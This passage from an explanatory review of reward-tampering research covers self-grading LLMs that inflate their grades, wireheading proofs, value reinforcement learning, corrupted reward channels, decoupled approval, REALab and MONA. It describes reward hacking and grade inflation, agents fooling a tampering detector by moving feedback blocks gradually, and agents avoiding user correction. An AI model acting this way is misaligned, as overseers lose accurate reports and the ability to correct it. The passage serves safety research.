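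This case matters to developers because models increasingly help judge their own work. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticizes its own replies, and the criticism helps produce its training data.

### Why full marks beat honest work

Africa and Ting first prove a lemma for an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The lemma assumes that a wireheading action, a_w, is available in every state and always gives an expected observed reward of 1, while no task-focused action gives more than r_task, which is less than 1. Then, in every state, a_w is worth at least 1 − r_task more than any task-focused action.

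For the proof, consider an agent that always takes a_w. It receives 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can get more. An agent that starts with a task action gets at most r_task now and at most γ/(1 − γ) afterwards. The difference is at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r_task + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r_task

With γ = 0.9 and r_task = 0.8, wireheading at every step has a return of 10, while a plan that starts with one honest step has a return of at most 9.8.

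The lemma holds even at γ = 0, so a shortsighted agent is no safer. This trick increases the reward immediately, unlike painting the lens in the blue-pixel room.

The lemma's conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions that the trick works as perfectly as the delusion box and that honest work earns less than full reward. A model that got every sum right could truthfully give itself 1 each time, so the lemma wouldn't apply to it. The lemma also describes the best policy without showing whether training will find it.

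A self-grading model fits most of these assumptions by construction. Its action is a pair (y, g), where y is the answer and g is the grade, and its reward is g. It can assign g = 1 to any answer, including nonsense.

### Three uses of the same grade

Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks. The models had to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarize news articles in one sentence. For the summaries, the true score was ROUGE, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and used one of three conditions:

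- In *Control*, the model only answers, and the true score is its reward.
- In *Honest*, the model also grades itself, but the true score is still its reward.
- In *Selfgrade*, the model's grade is its reward.

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, so they differ only in whether the grade sets the reward.

On summaries, Llama's reward in Selfgrade quickly rose to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In Control, both were about 0.20. Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks in Selfgrade, but Mistral inflated its grades and still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic, so a model can evidently learn a task and learn to inflate its grades at the same time.

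Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In Selfgrade, it was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. They suggest that models inflate more on ambiguous tasks because they can expect less reward for honest work there. But the difference may simply be due to the maximum grade of 1. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly and always gives itself a 1 has an inflation of exactly 0.20. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the models were less prone to inflate their grades on reviews.

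### Overconfidence without a reward for it

In Honest, inflation on summaries was still about 0.55, although the grade had no effect on the reward. On the other two tasks it was close to zero or negative. Africa and Ting attribute the 0.55 to overconfidence that the models had regardless of the reward.

Leaving the grade out of the reward removes the incentive to inflate it but adds no incentive to make it accurate. The training method updated the models on the answer and the grade together, so a good answer reinforced whatever grade followed it. For any given answer, these updates to the grade cancel out on average, because the reward is the same whichever grade the model writes. So the grades should stay roughly where they started, apart from chance and side effects of training the same network to write the answers.

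The measured overconfidence also depends on the metric used for comparison. A good summary can have a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference summary's. If a model gives a decent summary 0.75 and its ROUGE score is 0.20, the model counts as overconfident by 0.55, though a human reader might agree with the model's score.

Higher grades explain only part of the gap between 0.92 and 0.55. If accuracy in Honest was about 0.20, as in Control, the average grade there was about 0.75. In that case, Selfgrade raised grades by about 0.2, and worse summaries explain most of the rest of the gap.

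The experiment is good evidence that small models learn to inflate their own grades when those grades directly determine their reward. But typing a high number is about the simplest manipulation possible, and Africa and Ting acknowledge that larger models might resist it or exploit the grade more subtly. They also warn that a model that understands its situation could inflate its grade even when the grade doesn't affect its reward, for instance because developers use the grade to decide whether to deploy the model.

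When the reward comes from ROUGE, the model can't set its own score, but it can still raise that score without writing a better summary, perhaps by adding words that the reference probably contains. The remedies below have to be judged on how well they prevent the model both from changing the measurement and from exploiting a grader that works as intended.

### Reward as evidence

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes an agent that treats rewards as evidence about what its designers want. The agent assigns a probability C(u) to each of several candidate utility functions u, which score states of the world. A reward of r in state s rules out every candidate that does not give s a score of r.

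This alone changes nothing. In one of their examples, a chess agent can choose between a neutral position, worth 0, and losing the game. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as 1. If it loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, only the second function fits the evidence. The agent therefore expects to conclude that losing is good, and it values the plan at 1.

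Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's choice of actions. Let B(r | s) be the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s, and C(r | s) the probability, according to its candidates, that s deserves r. The agent may take an action only if

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward and every state that the action might lead to. After the agent loses and rigs the sensor, B(1 | s) is 1 but C(1 | s) is only 1/3, so this plan is forbidden. For the permitted actions, the value becomes

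V(a) = Σ_s B(s | a) Σ_u C(u) u(s)

which doesn't contain the observed reward at all. Losing honestly is worth 2/3 · (−1) + 1/3 · 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from what it observes. In Everitt and Hutter's example, deciding to open the fridge shouldn't change an agent's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. A self-deluding agent opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of its eyes.

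In a toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary agent always chose a state in which its sensor reported the highest reward. The restricted agent could usually choose only states with a working sensor. Some harmless tampering can pass the test. For example, the chess agent is allowed to choose the neutral position and fix its sensor at 0, because it would have observed 0 anyway, but it has no reason to fix the sensor.

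This method is attractive because designers don't have to list the forbidden tricks. They do need a set of candidate utility functions and a prior C that agrees with B whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter calculate C from states where the designers are sure there has been no tampering, and two such states were enough for the ten candidates in their experiment. Their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward.

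The restriction removes the incentive to falsify the reward signal. But the judge in this model sees the true state, so the proof does not cover an agent that hides error messages from an evaluator who reads only the log.

### When any reward might be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows that an agent can't learn the true reward without some assumption about which rewards are false. One such assumption is that the rewards in certain states are clean.

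In their example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot might suspect a fault and bake cakes instead, but the reward for baking cakes could be the false one.

For every world with true reward R*(s), there is an opposite world with true reward 1 − R*(s), in which a different pattern of corruption produces exactly the same observed rewards. The robot can't distinguish the two worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and its average true rewards in them add up to 1. If it earns 0.9 per step in one, it earns 0.1 in the other. An agent's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for its world. The theorem is that if every pattern of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

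Even in an easy environment, an agent that treats rewards as evidence and knows that only a few states are corrupted can settle in one of them for good, because nothing it observes contradicts the high reward there. With 100 risky states, it can lose 0.99 per step in the worst case, as much as an agent that maximizes the observed reward.

The robot learns about the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower. If at most q states corrupt the feedback, the robot can find the shower's true reward by asking from a state known to be safe, or from more than 2q different states. With q = 1, three states are enough, because at most one answer is false and the other two agree.

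Careful human evaluations in a laboratory could meet this condition. Stories could too, because they can describe almost any situation from anywhere. Watching what people do is less reliable, because the agent mainly learns about states within easy reach.

The designers still have to know q or a safe state, and the agent may have to explore for a very long time. The paper's upper limit on that time grows exponentially with how long it takes to cross the environment. Decoupled feedback also works only if errors depend on where the agent is. If people everywhere wrongly believe that robots belong in showers, a majority vote will also be wrong.

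Where richer feedback isn't available, the same paper recommends quantilization, which here means choosing at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupted and high rewards are common, the agent loses no more than about 0.06 reward per step. This wouldn't help with self-grading, because a model can give every bad answer a high grade, which makes false rewards common.

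### Planning with today's reward function

An agent might also rewrite the program that computes its reward. In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues study this in a version of their grid of rocks and diamonds. The reward function has one setting for rocks and one for diamonds, each either 1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the function initially rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip them itself by stepping on special tiles.

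An ordinary agent adds up the rewards that it will receive from whatever function is installed at the time. Under current-reward-function planning, the agent at step k instead scores the whole predicted future with the settings θ_k that it has now:

Σ_{t>k} R(s_t; θ_k) in place of Σ_{t>k} R(s_t; θ_t)

Flipping the settings later can't raise this score directly, just as an observation-utility agent gains nothing by rewriting its scoring program. But a new setting would change what the agent does afterwards, and its behaviour depends on whether it plans for that:

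| Agent | The user and the tiles | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes future observed reward | sets both rewards to 1 | rocks and diamonds |
| Uses today's function and foresees a change of goal | avoids both | rocks |
| Uses today's function and plans as if its goal will never change | has no reason to avoid the user or use the tiles | diamonds, after the correction |
| Tries to learn the intended reward from the user | goes to the user as soon as possible | diamonds |

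The agent that foresees a change of goal doesn't rewrite its reward function, but it also keeps the user from correcting it. The agent that ignores that possibility is easier to correct, but it pursues the wrong goal until somebody intervenes, and it won't protect a good reward function from accidents.

The agent that learns the intended reward can prepare for corrections. Its designers must specify how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake there can make the agent dismiss a valid correction. The agent also has a reason to get more information, possibly by unwelcome means such as forceful interrogation.

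These results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Otherwise, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. Even when the assumption holds, planning with today's function removes only the incentive to rewrite it. The agent can still score highly through false inputs or through behaviour that the function wrongly rewards. In Selfgrade, today's reward function already gives full reward for a grade of 1, so this kind of planning would make no difference.

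### Feedback on actions not taken

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. A person rates individual actions, rather than rewarding results, and considers each action's long-term consequences. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected approval, so it doesn't plan any further ahead itself.

An action can still interfere with its own rating. The agent could avoid this by describing each action and waiting for the rating before it acts, but then someone would have to be available at every step. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to get a similar effect without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out one, a, and asks for a rating of the other, k. Training then makes k more or less likely depending on the rating.

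Let δ(s, k) be the person's true approval of k, and suppose that tampering adds some amount c to whatever rating comes back. The average update is

E[(δ + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the change to the network that makes k more likely. The average of this term over the policy's own choices is always zero, so the tampering drops out. The expectation splits in this way only because c depends on a, which the agent drew independently of k. Ignored grades cancel out in Honest for the same mathematical reason.

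Suppose working has an approval of 1 and tampering has 0, but tampering adds 10 to every rating. If the agent is rated on the actions it takes, tampering gets a rating of 10 and working gets 1. With decoupled approval, an agent that tampers half the time sees an average rating of 6 for working and 5 for tampering. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so working still rates higher.

The proof fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own ratings. An assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good, for example. If tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p, those ratings average 10p, compared with 1 for working. Training then discourages tampering when p is below 10% and encourages it when p is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their guarantee still holds when such actions are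 rare enough, but they haven't proved it.

### A reward stored in two blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes the simulated 3D world used to test decoupled approval. This world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw like any other object. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later ones. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode.

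An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10:

| Feedback used in training | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
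| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, which the blocks can't affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent trained on true rewards had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came from using approval, before any decoupling. Agents that optimized one step at a time didn't seek out the blocks, and tampered only when they came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

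The detector caught every episode with tampering in recordings of a separate agent. But the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. This failure matters for the vault with several sensors, where researchers had tested detectors only on fixed data.

The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from true rewards, so it could score every action accurately. The agents also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human supervisor would have to predict the consequences of actions that nobody carries out, which is harder than judging what just happened.

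Decoupled approval therefore leaves the agent with nothing to gain from changing the measurement, provided that the change affects all ratings alike. It doesn't help when a supervisor sincerely approves of a bad action. For example, a supervisor who doesn't realize that a command will hide an error will rate it too highly, without any tampering.

### One step at a time

*MONA*, which uses the Camera Dropbox experiment, also relies on approval. It splits the reward for each action into an immediate part and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects:

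r = r^I + r^A

Training maximizes this sum one step at a time and passes no credit back from later steps. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer considers useful.

In an invented example, a language model writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and earns 1 point if the program passes. It passes strict tests 40% of the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits the test-writing step with that point, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the test-writing step only with the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives strict tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.1, the model learns to write strict tests, and its pass rate stays at 40%.

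That lower pass rate is no real loss if the programs are better, but there is a loss when the overseer doesn't understand a good idea. Suppose an unusual set of tests would catch more errors than the strict ones, but the overseer gives it only 0.3. The model won't learn to write those tests. *MONA* treats it as an advantage that the model has no reason to learn strategies the overseer can't understand, but this also keeps the model from learning any such strategies that would have helped.

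As in Camera Dropbox, MONA removes the incentive only for tricks that need preparation, whether they change the measurement or fool an intact judge. The model could still write a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. *MONA* presents this as a trade-off in which designers accept one-step tricks because they are easier to deal with.

Whether the tradeoff is a good one depends on how much an agent can do in one step. In a gridworld, a step moves the agent by one cell. Uesato and colleagues expect real uses of approval to involve larger actions, such as instructions to another program, because people find these easier to rate. One such instruction can set off a long series of smaller actions, which may include tampering. A self-grading model already produces its grade within a single step, so optimizing one step at a time would not reduce the inflation in Selfgrade.
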